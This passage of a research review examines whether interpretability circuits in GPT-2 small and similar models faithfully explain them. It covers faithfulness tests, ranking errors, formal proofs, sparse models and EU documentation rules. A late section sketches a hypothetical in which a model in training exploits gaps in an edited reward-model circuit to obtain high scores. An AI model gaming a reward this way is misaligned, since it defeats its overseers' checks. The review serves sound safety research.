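| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
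|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |

The compiled circuits pass every test, which suggests that the tests can be used to identify a correct circuit. The other circuits' failures are not equally important. Failing the equivalence test is weak evidence that a circuit behaves differently from its model, because the test counts how often the circuit's logit difference is higher than the model's and ignores by how much. A circuit whose logit difference was 0.01 below the model's on every prompt would fail, while one that was 3 logits too high on half of the prompts and 3 too low on the rest would pass.

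The independence failures are more informative. They indicate that the rest of the network still contains information about the task when the circuit's signals come from another prompt, so the IOI, greater-than and docstring circuits do not account for everything relevant. A pass means only that the test found no violation, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their equivalence and independence tests miss violations.

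The minimality failures partly reflect how Conmy and colleagues wrote the edge lists. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the greater-than circuit's edges and about a fifth of the IOI circuit's without much effect on faithfulness. But about two-thirds of the IOI edges connect heads to MLPs, and Conmy and colleagues included all of these without testing each one, so the IOI failure is weak evidence about whether the 26 heads belong in the circuit. As Shi and colleagues removed more IOI edges, faithfulness sometimes improved and sometimes worsened, which they link to components that work against the right answer. The docstring circuit passed the minimality test, although they could remove a few of its edges without harm. Random edges in its small model have almost no effect, so even a weak circuit edge has a large effect by comparison.

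The circuits did better on easier tests. The IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90 per cent of the model's edges, and the docstring circuit was more faithful than random circuits containing 30 per cent. Shi and colleagues conclude that the circuits are far from being random parts of the model. However, this test is easy to pass, because a random circuit fails if it misses even one essential edge. If each edge had an independent 90 per cent chance of inclusion, a random circuit would have about a one-in-a-trillion chance of including all 262 edges of the greater-than circuit.

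Shi and colleagues also tested removing the circuits as well as isolating them. On IOI and greater-than, replacing only the circuit's signals with those from a different prompt moved the output further from the model's than replacing every signal in the model did. This did not happen when signals were set to zero. A network that mixes signals from two prompts can evidently behave less like the original than one that receives every signal from the wrong prompt. They warn that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge the circuit.

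### Many explanations can fit the same network

More than one circuit could pass all of these tests. Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data can determine a single set of parameter values. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual tests can likewise determine a single explanation of a network, using networks small enough to check every possible circuit.

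One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The researchers ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network deleted and found 85 that reproduced the output perfectly. They then interpreted the neurons in each circuit as logic gates by dividing each neuron's activations into ranges that stand for 0 and 1. An interpretation was valid if every neuron behaved as its gate should, given the interpretation of its inputs. The circuits averaged 535.8 valid interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

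They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that carry it out. To test a match, they changed a step in the algorithm, made the corresponding change to the neurons, and checked whether both gave the same output. This is stricter than only comparing outputs because it also tests the intermediate steps. They tried only two algorithms on the XOR network and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. The network's neurons could therefore support two different accounts of how it works.

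The median number of valid interpretations rose from 38 in networks with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 in networks with five. No network had exactly one valid interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of interpretations, at least up to four gates, presumably because the network had less spare capacity.

Some of the 85 XOR circuits probably contain others, so a preference for small circuits would shorten the list. But Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity did not narrow the candidates to one explanation in their experiments. A more serious limitation is that XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the random noise the researchers added. A circuit for IOI has to match the model on thousands of sentences, which should rule out many more candidates. Méloux and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over to language models,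 but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at larger scale should explain why.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of pretrained language models as they answered questions. Alternative explanations were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. If the same holds for other tasks, the docstring circuit should have more alternatives than the IOI circuit, because the right argument leads by only 0.5 logits on average in the docstring model, while the right name leads by about 3.5 in GPT-2 small.

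Having several circuits is a smaller problem if they all do the same thing, as the copying circuits that Makou and colleagues found seem to. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that varying seven choices in the analysis produced circuits that were not functionally interchangeable. Makou and colleagues changed how common the words in the prompts were, while *Explanation Multiplicity* changed the analysis itself, so its circuits may partly be answers to different questions.

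Whether a single explanation is necessary depends on its purpose. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues point out that researchers could likewise accept any explanation that lets them predict and control a network. This works only if the explanations agree on the predictions that matter. Two circuits that match on IOI sentences may lead to different predictions about what happens when someone retrains the model or disables a head, and a claim about the model's own mechanism also covers those cases. To reduce the number of acceptable explanations, Méloux and colleagues recommend requiring an explanation to account for the components it leaves out, and testing it against several criteria at once.

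### How isolating a circuit changes it

The tests so far rely on the assumption that components work the same way in an isolated circuit as in the full model. This can fail when a head in the circuit receives some of its input from components outside it, because the experimenters have replaced those signals. The head then computes something different, even though the experimenters did not change the head itself. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues call this context distortion. One circuit may then score higher than another merely because the replacement signals disrupt it less.

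To see whether this misleads researchers, Geng and colleagues compared pairs of circuits with the same number of components. They measured each circuit's average KL divergence on 100 validation prompts, and its answer agreement with the model (or, for greater-than, its share of valid years) on 100 others. They ran each prompt three times, each time with replacement signals from a different prompt. They counted a pair as misranked when the circuit with the lower KL divergence also had the lower agreement or share of valid years.

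They covered IOI, greater-than, docstring completion and a task in which GPT-2 small completes acronyms. They also used ten small models from InterpBench, a benchmark of partly artificial transformers with known mechanisms.

The first experiment used rival circuits made by swapping some of the published circuit's edges for others. No search method was involved, so any misranking had to come from the scores. With resampling, KL misranked 6.1 per cent of IOI pairs, 4.4 per cent of greater-than pairs and 5.6 per cent of docstring pairs. With zero ablation, the figure for greater-than rose to 53.4 per cent. In those misranked pairs, the circuit with the better KL score had a rate of valid answers that was 26 percentage points lower on average.

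They then ran four search methods 30 times each per task and compared the resulting circuits. The methods were ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG and Edge-SP, which uses gradient descent to learn which edges to keep. The table gives the results for the four tasks in pretrained models. The losses are the average difference in agreement within the misranked pairs, in percentage points.

| Search method | Misranked, resampling | Average loss | Misranked, zero ablation | Average loss |
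|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 | 44.1% | 4.1 |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 | 37.6% | 1.4 |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 | 39.9% | 1.4 |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 2.0 | 42.9% | 11.8 |

Under resampling, KL ranked the worse circuit above the better one in 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs. Overall, logit difference and probability difference did only slightly better, misranking 16.4 and 17.6 per cent of pairs, compared with 18.0 per cent for KL.

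The losses under resampling were small, however. Half of the misranked pairs differed by no more than 0.67 points, and only 36 of 959 differed by 5 points or more. On IOI, greater-than and docstring completion, each circuit gave 300 answers (100 prompts with three replacements each), so 0.67 points is a difference of two answers. Another sample of prompts could easily reverse a lead that small. The results show that KL is unreliable for choosing between almost equally good circuits, but not that it often ranks a much worse circuit higher under resampling. Large mistakes were much more common under zero ablation.

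### Restoring signals from the intact model

Geng and colleagues then tested whether context distortion causes the misrankings. They chose 100 misranked pairs in which the circuits differed by at least 0.5 points (3.4 on average) and KL made the same mistake on both sets of prompts. They ran each pair again with the circuits unchanged, but gave some of the connections outside the circuit the signals that the intact model produces on the clean prompt.

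They searched for repairs by restoring the signals entering randomly selected eligible components. They tried ten selections at each of five levels, starting with 80 per cent of the components and ending with 5 per cent. A repair counted only if KL ranked the originally better circuit higher on both the validation and the held-out prompts. They found a repair for 96 of the 100 pairs, including 49 of the 50 that KL had misranked under resampling. For 60 pairs, they found a repair at the 5 per cent level, where the typical repair restored 17 connections into a single component.

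This shows that KL's ranking of two circuits can depend on a few signals that neither circuit is meant to explain. It is weaker evidence that distorting those signals caused the original mistake. The researchers made up to 50 attempts per pair and ran no matched random controls. If each attempt had an independent 10 per cent chance of reversing a ranking for some unrelated reason, 50 attempts would produce at least one reversal 99.5 per cent of the time. Checking the repair on new prompts rules out a fluke of the first set, but not a general tendency for rankings to flip. A useful control would apply the same procedure to pairs that KL ranked correctly. If restoring signals reversed correct rankings about as often as it fixed wrong ones, the 96 repairs would show only that the rankings are easy to reverse.

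Geng and colleagues do not propose restoration as a better way to score circuits. The restored signals may contain information that the circuit could not have computed, so a circuit could score well by using an answer computed by the rest of the model.

### Is answer agreement a fair judge?

One objection to this study is that the researchers measured answer agreement under resampling too, so context distortion affects both the score and the measure used to check it. The circuit with higher agreement may just be less disrupted by signals from other prompts. KL and agreement can also differ legitimately, for example when the model's top two answers are nearly tied. A researcher who wants to match the full distribution could reasonably prefer the circuit with lower KL.

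The objection is strongest for greater-than, where the measure was correctness, because a circuit can give valid years more often than another without being more like the model. About a quarter of the 959 misrankings under resampling come from this task.

Geng and colleagues accept that the two measures may rank circuits differently. They ask whether relying on KL leads researchers to choose circuits that reproduce the model's answers less well, and by how much. To find out, they vary the score used to choose circuits and keep the agreement test the same. They also offer evidence that agreement tracks damage to a circuit. The known mechanisms in InterpBench agree with their models on 97.3 to 100 per cent of answers. Replacing 10 per cent of the published IOI circuit's edges lowered average agreement from 99 to 87 per cent, and replacing half of them lowered it to 53 per cent.

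This is a good defence of agreement as a rough measure, but it does not justify treating a difference of one point as meaningful. In the InterpBench results, a researcher who picked the circuit with the best agreement would usually have passed over the known mechanism. Circuits found by EAP-IG were the same size as the known mechanism, but had higher average agreement on nine of the ten tasks and tied with it on the tenth. On one task, they agreed with the model on every answer, while the known mechanism agreed on 97.8 per cent. The EAP-IG circuits may still share most of their important edges with the known mechanism, since the reference circuits keep every outgoing connection of each component and probably include many that do nothing. Geng and colleagues themselves say that a circuit can match the model's outputs without recovering its mechanism, so their study is about errors in ranking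 behaviour.

### What 99 per cent agreement means for the worst cases

The IOI circuit usually gives the same answer as the full model, though it does fail on some prompts. Geng and colleagues found that the published circuit, with 963 edges, agreed with GPT-2 small on 99 per cent of answers under resampling. In the million-pair experiment, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found matched prompts on which the circuit confidently named the giver instead of the recipient.

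The 99 per cent figure has limits too. All of the IOI prompts used one order of names. Circuits with three-quarters of their edges replaced still agreed with the model 48 per cent of the time, about the rate expected from guessing randomly between two names. This suggests that the researchers compared only which of the two names each network preferred. If so, the 99 per cent could include prompts on which the circuit's top answer is another word, such as "them". The rate also depends on how experimenters run the circuit, since Zhang and colleagues found only 91.2 per cent agreement when they kept whole heads instead of individual edges.

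The docstring circuit, tested here with 24 edges, does much worse, agreeing with its model on only 34 per cent of answers. Circuits of the same size from the best search method averaged 37 per cent, so the small number of edges may partly explain the low score. Because the docstring circuit's outputs usually don't match the model's, they can't be used to argue that the two share a mechanism. The greater-than circuit gave a valid year 99.7 per cent of the time, which confirms that it can do the task but not that it chooses the same years as the model.

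A small sample can also show high agreement while missing rare, severe errors. In the million matched IOI pairs, one pair in 10,000 had a KL divergence above 5.34 nats. A test with 300 answers would have about a 3 per cent chance of including any such pair.

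## Can a circuit be made to hold on every input?

Because small samples can miss rare failures, researchers have looked for guarantees that cover more than the prompts they happen to test. Three kinds of guarantee are easy to confuse:

| Guarantee | What may vary | Known failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| The circuit matches the model on every input in a region | The clean input | The IOI circuit names the giver in some sentences |
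| The circuit matches the model under every allowed replacement signal | The corrupted input | The docstring circuit answers "file" after one unusual corrupted prompt |
| The search finds the same circuit when its data change | The prompts used to find the circuit | Searches on IOI and greater-than return different edges for different samples |

On greater-than, testing alone comes close to a guarantee because there are few enough possible pairs to test nearly all of them. Hanna and colleagues' 120 nouns, seven centuries and fewer than 100 start years per century make fewer than 84,000 clean prompts, each with only one matched corrupted prompt. If uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso sampled their million matched pairs evenly from the same lists, they probably missed at most one or two of the possible pairs. The maximum they observed, 0.60 nats, is then very likely the true maximum for this dataset.

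IOI has far too many prompts to test every one. A list of 50 names gives about 250 million ways to fill the five name slots in a matched pair, not counting changes to the place and object.

### Proofs over a region of inputs

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use neural network verifiers, programs that try to prove a statement about a network's output for every input in a continuous region. Let G be the model, C the circuit, and α the signals that replace everything outside the circuit. With α fixed, the circuit is input-robust on a region Z if

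‖C(z, α) − G(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z in Z,

where δ is the tolerance and the double bars measure the distance between the two outputs. Z is typically a set of small neighbourhoods around sample inputs. With the clean input x fixed instead, the circuit is patching-robust if

‖C(x, α) − G(x)‖ ≤ δ for every α that the model can produce on an input in Z.

The toy model from the explanation of resampling shows the difference. For an embedding e, the full model outputs 12e + 16e². The circuit lacks the edge from S to Q. If Q instead receives S's signal from a corrupted embedding of 2, the circuit outputs 12e + (e + 6)². Both output 88 at e = 2, so a test at that point alone finds a perfect match. Between 1.9 and 2.1 their outputs differ by up to 4.95, so the circuit is input-robust over that range for δ = 5 but not for δ = 4.

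For patching robustness, the clean embedding stays at 1 while the corrupted embedding varies. When the corrupted embedding is between 0.9 and 1.1, the circuit's output stays within 2.49 of the model's, but at an embedding of 2 the error is 33.

A verifier normally examines one network, but these properties involve two, so Hadad and colleagues join the model and a copy of the circuit into a single network. To check input robustness, they feed both halves the same input and hold the signals outside the circuit at α. The verifier then tries to prove that no input in Z makes the two outputs differ by more than δ. To check patching robustness, they give the halves separate inputs. The model processes the corrupted input and passes its signals to the copy, where they replace the signals outside the circuit.

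The search starts with the whole network and removes a component only if the verifier can prove that the property still holds. Hadad and colleagues used small image classifiers to compare this search with a version that checks the property only on sampled inputs. The components were neurons in the classifier for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and convolutional filters in the classifiers for the other three datasets.

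| Dataset | Size, sampled search | Robust across the region | Size, proved search | Time for proved search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The proved circuits were all robust, as the procedure requires, and had only about one to three more components on average. The sampled searches took less than a third of a second. Results for patching robustness were similar. Between 33 and 63 per cent of the circuits found with zero or mean ablation were robust, and finding a proved circuit took up to 90 minutes.

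Proofs can also fix a flaw in the earlier tests of minimality, where adding a component could make a faithful circuit unfaithful. Hadad and colleagues show that this cannot happen if the circuit has both kinds of robustness, the patching region includes the input region, and every mixture of signals from different inputs could also come from a single input. Their search then ends with a circuit from which no group of components can be removed. However, even the toy model violates the last condition, because no input makes S output 3 while Q outputs 64, and a transformer is unlikely to satisfy it either.

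Language models pose two further problems. The first is their size. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers cannot handle state-of-the-art models. Even GPT-2 small would need a separate proof for each of its 32,491 edges, and each proof would involve a much larger network than those tested. The second is that text comes in separate tokens. A small neighbourhood around the embedding of "Stephen" is unlikely to contain any other name, so a proof for that neighbourhood would not cover "Joshua". A region wide enough to include every name would be much harder to verify.

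If a proof showed that no logit in the circuit differs from the model's by more than δ on any input, then no log-probability could differ by more than 2δ, and KL divergence could not exceed 2δ nats. In the worst matched IOI pair that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso print, the model's logit for "Stephen" is 3.34 above the logit for its next choice. A proven δ below 1.67 would have ruled out the circuit's answer, "Jacob".

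### Certifying the search instead of the output

The method in *Certified Circuits* addresses the instability of automatic searches. It can be used with any existing search, such as EAP-IG:

1. Delete each prompt from the dataset with probability p.
2. Run the search on the remaining prompts and record the edges it selects.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times with new random deletions.
4. Include an edge if it appears in more than a share τ of the runs, and exclude it if it is absent from more than τ. Otherwise abstain, which also leaves the edge out of the circuit.

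The vote comes with a radius, the number of prompts that someone could add, remove or replace without reversing a decision:

r = ⌊ln(1.5 − τ) / ln p⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down.

The IOI experiment used p = 0.95 and τ = 0.90, which gives a radius of 9. An edited prompt can affect a run only if it is not deleted. The chance that all nine edited prompts are deleted is 0.95⁹, or 63 per cent, so the edits can change an edge's share of the votes by at most 37 percentage points. An edge with 90 per cent of the votes therefore keeps at least 53 per cent, but a tenth edit could push it just below half.

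This argument proves that the edits cannot reverse an edge's majority, which is useful but weaker than the paper's headline guarantee that the circuit remains unchanged. An edge with a 53 per cent majority is below the 90 per cent threshold, so the method would abstain and drop it. An edge on which the method first abstained could also enter the circuit after the edits.

The greater-than certificate, which has a radius of 50, has another weakness. It is based on 100 prompts and a deletion rate of 99 per cent, so each run keeps one prompt on average, and about 37 per cent of runs keep none. The result therefore depends heavily on how the search treats an empty dataset.

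In GPT-2 small, the certified circuits matched the accuracy of ordinary EAP-IG circuits with fewer edges. On IOI, both reached 100 per cent accuracy, but the certified circuit used 12.9 per cent of the model's edges and the ordinary circuit used 30 per cent. On greater-than, the certified circuit used 1 per cent and the ordinary circuit 4 per cent. The certified IOI circuit still has about 4,200 edges, four times as many as the list that Conmy and colleagues made from the published circuit. On IOI sentences with distracting clauses, the best certified circuit needed 49 per cent of the edges.

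The certificate does not guarantee that a circuit agrees with the model. A search that returned the same ten useless edges for every dataset would get a perfect certificate. A stable IOI circuit could still output the giver's name instead of the recipient's on some sentences. The accuracy scores measure behaviour, but only on 100 test prompts for each version of a task.

### Retraining the model around a smaller circuit

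If a model spreads a task over many edges, researchers can also change the model. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) alternates between cutting edges and retraining. Each round ranks the remaining edges with a version of EAP-IG and cuts the weakest (30 per cent at first). It then trains an adapter, a small set of weights added to the frozen model, to reduce the KL divergence between the circuit's output and the original model's.

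The procedure keeps a cut only if task accuracy stays within 5 percentage points of its starting value and perplexity (a measure of how poorly the model predicts text) rises by no more than 5 per cent on a separate set of prompts. Otherwise, it restores the previous state and tries a smaller cut.

Senthil Kumar tested eight models on four tasks, including IOI and docstring completion but not greater-than. The circuits varied greatly in size:

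| Model | Edges in the model | IOI circuit | Docstring circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 2,041 | 58 | 144 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8,993 | 18 | 519 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 3,537 | 12 | 3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 13,833 | 169 | 1,877 |

These edges are coarser than those in the published lists because all the heads in a layer share one input. An edge into a layer of GPT-2 small therefore represents 36 edges in the usual graph (12 heads with three inputs each). The docstring circuit in GPT-2 small also gave the correct answer on only 44 per cent of test prompts.

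The median KL on test prompts was 0.048 nats for IOI and 0.089 for docstring completion. Comparing these with the much higher averages of 0.59 and 1.38 for the published circuits on matched pairs is misleading, mainly because Senthil Kumar's medians measure each circuit against the retrained model. They also cover eight models, which do not include the four-layer model in which the docstring circuit was found. His corrupted IOI prompts keep both names in the opening clause and change only the giver's second mention, so signals from outside the circuit still favour the two relevant names.

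The IOI circuit had a median KL divergence of 0.056 from the original GPT-2 small, compared with 0.50 for an equally accurate circuit found without retraining. Across all tasks and models, the median was 0.215. These medians describe typical behaviour, and Senthil Kumar reports no worst-case scores. Some docstring circuits fell to zero accuracy when averages replaced the corrupted signals, so low KL under one kind of replacement did not carry over to another.

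The retrained circuit resembles the published mechanism but does not reproduce it. In GPT-2 small it typically uses 24 heads, 17 of which are among the 26 that Wang and colleagues identified. Senthil Kumar swapped the signals from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers between pairs of prompts. In the retrained circuit, the answer changed as the published account predicts in 93 per cent of cases, compared with only 64.5 per cent in the unmodified model. The account therefore fits the retrained circuit better than the model that Wang and colleagues studied. Most of the retained edges already ranked highly in the original models, but retraining changed the underlying weights, so the same edges may now carry different computations.

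Retraining also affected behaviour outside the tasks. Perplexity rose by a median of 9 per cent on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text that was not used to decide which cuts to accept. A researcher could deploy the retrained model and study its circuit directly, but to understand the original model they would still have to show that the two models work alike.

Senthil Kumar tested every subset of each of the 19 circuits small enough to check exhaustively, 5,952 subsets in total. For 11 of these circuits, no smaller subset met the accuracy requirement on the 200 prompts used.

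### Models with few connections from the start

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained models in which most weights are zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron therefore has few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread one computation across many components.

They tested the models on 20 simple tasks in Python code, such as closing a string with the right quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still did it well when they replaced every other activation with its average over the training data. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. One circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another records whether it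 is single or double, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the string.

Some of the evidence from sparse models extends to ordinary models. One sparse model tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over the text so far. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute this average and make the model close too few brackets. It did, and ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. This suggests that they use a similar mechanism, although different mechanisms can fail in the same way.

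They also trained "bridges", which translate signals between a sparse model and an existing ordinary one. When they changed the sparse model's record of which quotation mark opened a string and translated that change across, the ordinary model became much more likely to close the string with the other type. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon. Both tests show that the sparse model can help locate information in an ordinary model, but neither establishes that the two have the same circuit.

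*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many single weights in sparse models have an understandable role, which is not true of ordinary models. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

Small, readable circuits can still be unfaithful to the sparse model itself. *Weight Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the work with a simplified IOI task, in which the model completes sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Rita urged" with "him" or "her". Drori searched for circuits using only prompts with one male and one female name. On these prompts, a circuit can succeed by choosing the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name, without using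 the first.

The full model was right on 81 per cent of prompts where both names had the same gender, so it could not have relied on this shortcut, but many of the circuits got almost all of those prompts wrong. The search even found a circuit of about 30 nodes that performed a nonsense task with over 95 per cent accuracy, predicting "is" after male names and "when" after female ones. About ten nodes were enough for the equivalent real task.

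Drori replaced signals with zeros, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages (mean ablation), so Drori's experiments do not show that the original circuits are equally unreliable. Drori blames the search and leaves open whether sparse training is useful. Gao and colleagues had warned that mean ablation is an imperfect test and that full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing.

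### Searching for circuits against the worst case

In 2024, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso proposed using worst-case scores in the circuit search itself. ACDC, for example, would delete an edge only if the highest KL over many pairs of prompts, rather than the average, stayed below a limit. They hoped this would improve both average and worst-case performance. No published study appears to have tried it on the three tasks, so whether it would repair the IOI and docstring circuits is unknown.

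The search by Hadad and colleagues also removes a component only after bounding the largest possible error. But it bounds differences in logits instead of KL, and it works only on small networks.

For language models, the closest method is the one in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire. It splits a model's weight matrices into simple pieces that add up to the original weights. During training, the method looks for pieces such that only a few are needed on any input. An adversary chooses how much of each of the others to remove, trying to make the output as wrong as possible, and the pieces have to preserve the output anyway. This keeps a piece from being judged unnecessary just because removing it cancels the effect of removing another.

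Bushnaq and colleagues applied this to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They traced circuits for gendered pronouns and closing brackets, and changed the model's predictions about emotions by editing its weights by hand. Their adversary searches for the most damaging removals on ordinary training inputs, but it does not look for the worst input or rule out a more damaging removal.

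In a comment on Drori's post, a researcher who works on this method warns that an adversary with complete freedom can break even a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise. The method therefore requires the adversary to choose one pattern of removals for a whole batch of inputs. A search based on worst-case KL would need a similar restriction. Otherwise it might add edges just to resist one unusual corrupted prompt, such as the one behind most of the worst mixed docstring pairs.

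## Are circuits sound enough evidence for safety decisions?

Nobody can yet prove that a language-model circuit matches its model on every input, so anyone who bases a safety decision on one has to rely on tests that sample prompts. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso argue that this is too risky with the circuits researchers have now:

1. A circuit that supports a guarantee, or a safety-critical system, has to describe the network's behaviour on all inputs.
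2. Rare exceptions matter, because attackers look for them and optimisation can find them without anyone intending it.
3. The IOI and docstring circuits fail on some ordinary inputs.
4. Safety measures therefore need more robust circuits.

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso's experiments establish only the failures on ordinary inputs. They illustrate the danger from optimisation with a hypothetical reward model, a network that scores another model's outputs during training. Suppose researchers edit a circuit in the reward model so that its scores fit human values better. If components outside the circuit determine the score for some unusual kind of text, the edit will not work there, and the model in training can get high scores by producing that text. They concede that "this remains speculation" without specific safety measures that use circuits.

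The example is plausible because selection can make rare events common. If one output in 10,000 exploits the gap, 50,000 outputs have a 99.3 per cent chance of including at least one that does, and training reinforces the outputs that score highest.

However, the model may still behave correctly on a prompt where the circuit disagrees with it. In the worst matched IOI pairs, the full model gives the right name and only the circuit is wrong, so an attacker would gain nothing from them. The harm comes when someone trusts the circuit, for example by skipping a test because the circuit makes the model look safe.

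Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also expect the circuits to do worse on unfamiliar inputs, such as one in which Mary secretly plans to give someone an atomic bomb, but they did not test this. They leave open whether researchers can repair the failures one by one. Some failures follow a pattern, but others look random, which could mean that circuits are inherently limited as explanations.

### From GPT-2 small to current systems

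All this evidence comes from GPT-2 small, released in 2019, and an even smaller model with four layers. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) write that their team at Google DeepMind gives such models low priority. They consider GPT-2 small so different from the most capable models that researchers can easily end up studying quirks that do not generalise. They also point out that most interpretability techniques work poorly on long chains of reasoning and on models that act in complex environments.

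We cannot use the failure rates for the three circuits to estimate how often a circuit in a current system would fail, but a good average can hide rare failures in a model of any size. The three tasks were also favourable cases because they used short templates and one-token answers, and researchers studied each circuit by hand. If circuits can fail even on such tasks, a circuit for something as complex as deception would need strong evidence of its own.

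Longer outputs also make the standard harder to meet, because KL divergence adds up over a sequence. The greater-than circuit averaged 0.08 nats on matched pairs, which is very low for one token. If a circuit diverged that much at every step of a 500-token answer, the total would be 40 nats.

### What EU law requires

Circuits could also serve as evidence for regulators. The European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to prepare technical documentation before the system goes on the market and keep it up to date, according to Springlex's *Article 11 Technical documentation* (2024), an unofficial copy of the law. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the minimum contents, beginning with a general description covering the system's purpose, provider and version.

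*Explanation Multiplicity*, a study by Ajay Mahale, quotes further duties from the consolidated text of July 2026. Providers must describe the general logic of the system and its algorithms under point 2(b) of the annex, and assess which technical measures people need to interpret the outputs under point 2(e). Article 86(1) gives people affected by certain automated decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role.

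None of these passages mentions circuits. Point 2(b) also covers design choices and what the system is meant to optimise, which suggests that a provider could describe the general logic without tracing components inside the network. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) observe that such laws set goals for transparency but leave the method open, and that official guidance on the Act does not settle how much transparency it requires. A provider could therefore offer a circuit as evidence, but probably does not have to.

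### Would two analysts file the same explanation?

Mahale asked whether two competent analysts, given the same model and software, would give compatible explanations. The study used GPT-2 small, the IOI task and the code library that Miller and colleagues released with their work on faithfulness scores. Mahale fixed the plan in advance and took every option from a published implementation. The last column of the table shows how often two analysts' explanations would still differ if they agreed on that one setting.

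| Setting | Options | Pairs that still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | 4 | 59.4% |
| Ablation method | 7 | 70.1% |
| Search objective | 7 | 70.2% |
| Size threshold | 3 | 70.7% |
| Type of corrupted prompt | 4 | 70.9% |
| Prompt wording | 2 | 72.3% |
| Random seed | 5 | 73.1% |

Two of the ablation methods do not use corrupted prompts, so these settings combine in 18,480 ways. An error in the library crashed every run that used one of the search objectives. Mahale did not fix the error, because the study was also a test of the library, and ran the other 15,840 combinations.

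A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement for the documentation. The main version gives the layers where most of the circuit lies (early, middle or late) and its size (sparse, moderate or distributed).

Only 7,561 combinations produced a statement. In the other 8,279, no circuit met the threshold for the chosen metric. The losses were very uneven:

| Metric | What it measures | Combinations discarded |
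|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Damage from removing the circuit | 0.3% |
| KL divergence | Distance from the model's output | 63.0% |
| Logit difference | Preference for the right name | 67.9% |
| Sufficiency | Performance of the circuit alone | 77.9% |

Just over half of the statements therefore concern comprehensiveness, the damage from removing a circuit. This is a weakness, since Shi and colleagues warned that this damage is not enough to judge a circuit.

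If n(c) is the number of combinations that give statement c, and N is the total of 7,561, then

share of pairs that differ = 1 − Σ n(c)(n(c) − 1) / (N(N − 1)).

The result was 73.2 per cent, compared with a maximum of 88.9 per cent for the nine statements that occurred. The most common statement, at 41.1 per cent of the total, described a distributed circuit in the early layers. The next most common, at 28.5 per cent, contradicted it by describing a sparse circuit in the late layers for the same model and task.

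Much of the disagreement concerns size. When Mahale left size out of the statement and compared only circuits with the same number of edges, 27.1 per cent of pairs still differed, above the 20 per cent limit set in advance. All of these differences were among the smaller circuits, where Mahale's results imply that about 45 per cent of equal-sized pairs differed. Statements about circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges all agreed, probably because circuits that large include nearly every component.

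Size also distorts the comparison with random circuits. Between circuits of equal size, statements differed in 27.5 per cent of pairs for circuits from real searches and 42.3 per cent for random circuits. This suggests that the searches find information about the model, though not enough for analysts to agree. When pairs of all sizes are included, the order reverses, to 73.2 per cent for real searches and 67.7 per cent for random circuits, because random circuits with 1,000 or more edges touch all 156 heads and MLPs and so always give the same statement.

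The circuits also disagree on more than wording. Any two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60 per cent of prompts, almost exactly the rate expected by chance given their accuracy. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.015. It did not exceed 0.047 at any size, so even the accurate circuits mostly made their mistakes on different prompts.

### A rule for filing

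Mahale proposes that a provider may file a statement at tolerance α only if

share of combinations that give the most common statement ≥ 1 − α.

Tolerances of 5, 10 and 20 per cent require shares of 95, 90 and 80 per cent. The IOI statements reach 41.1 per cent and fail at all three tolerances. The vaguest version, which is written for a person affected by a decision and has only two possible statements, reaches 72.9 per cent and also fails at all three.

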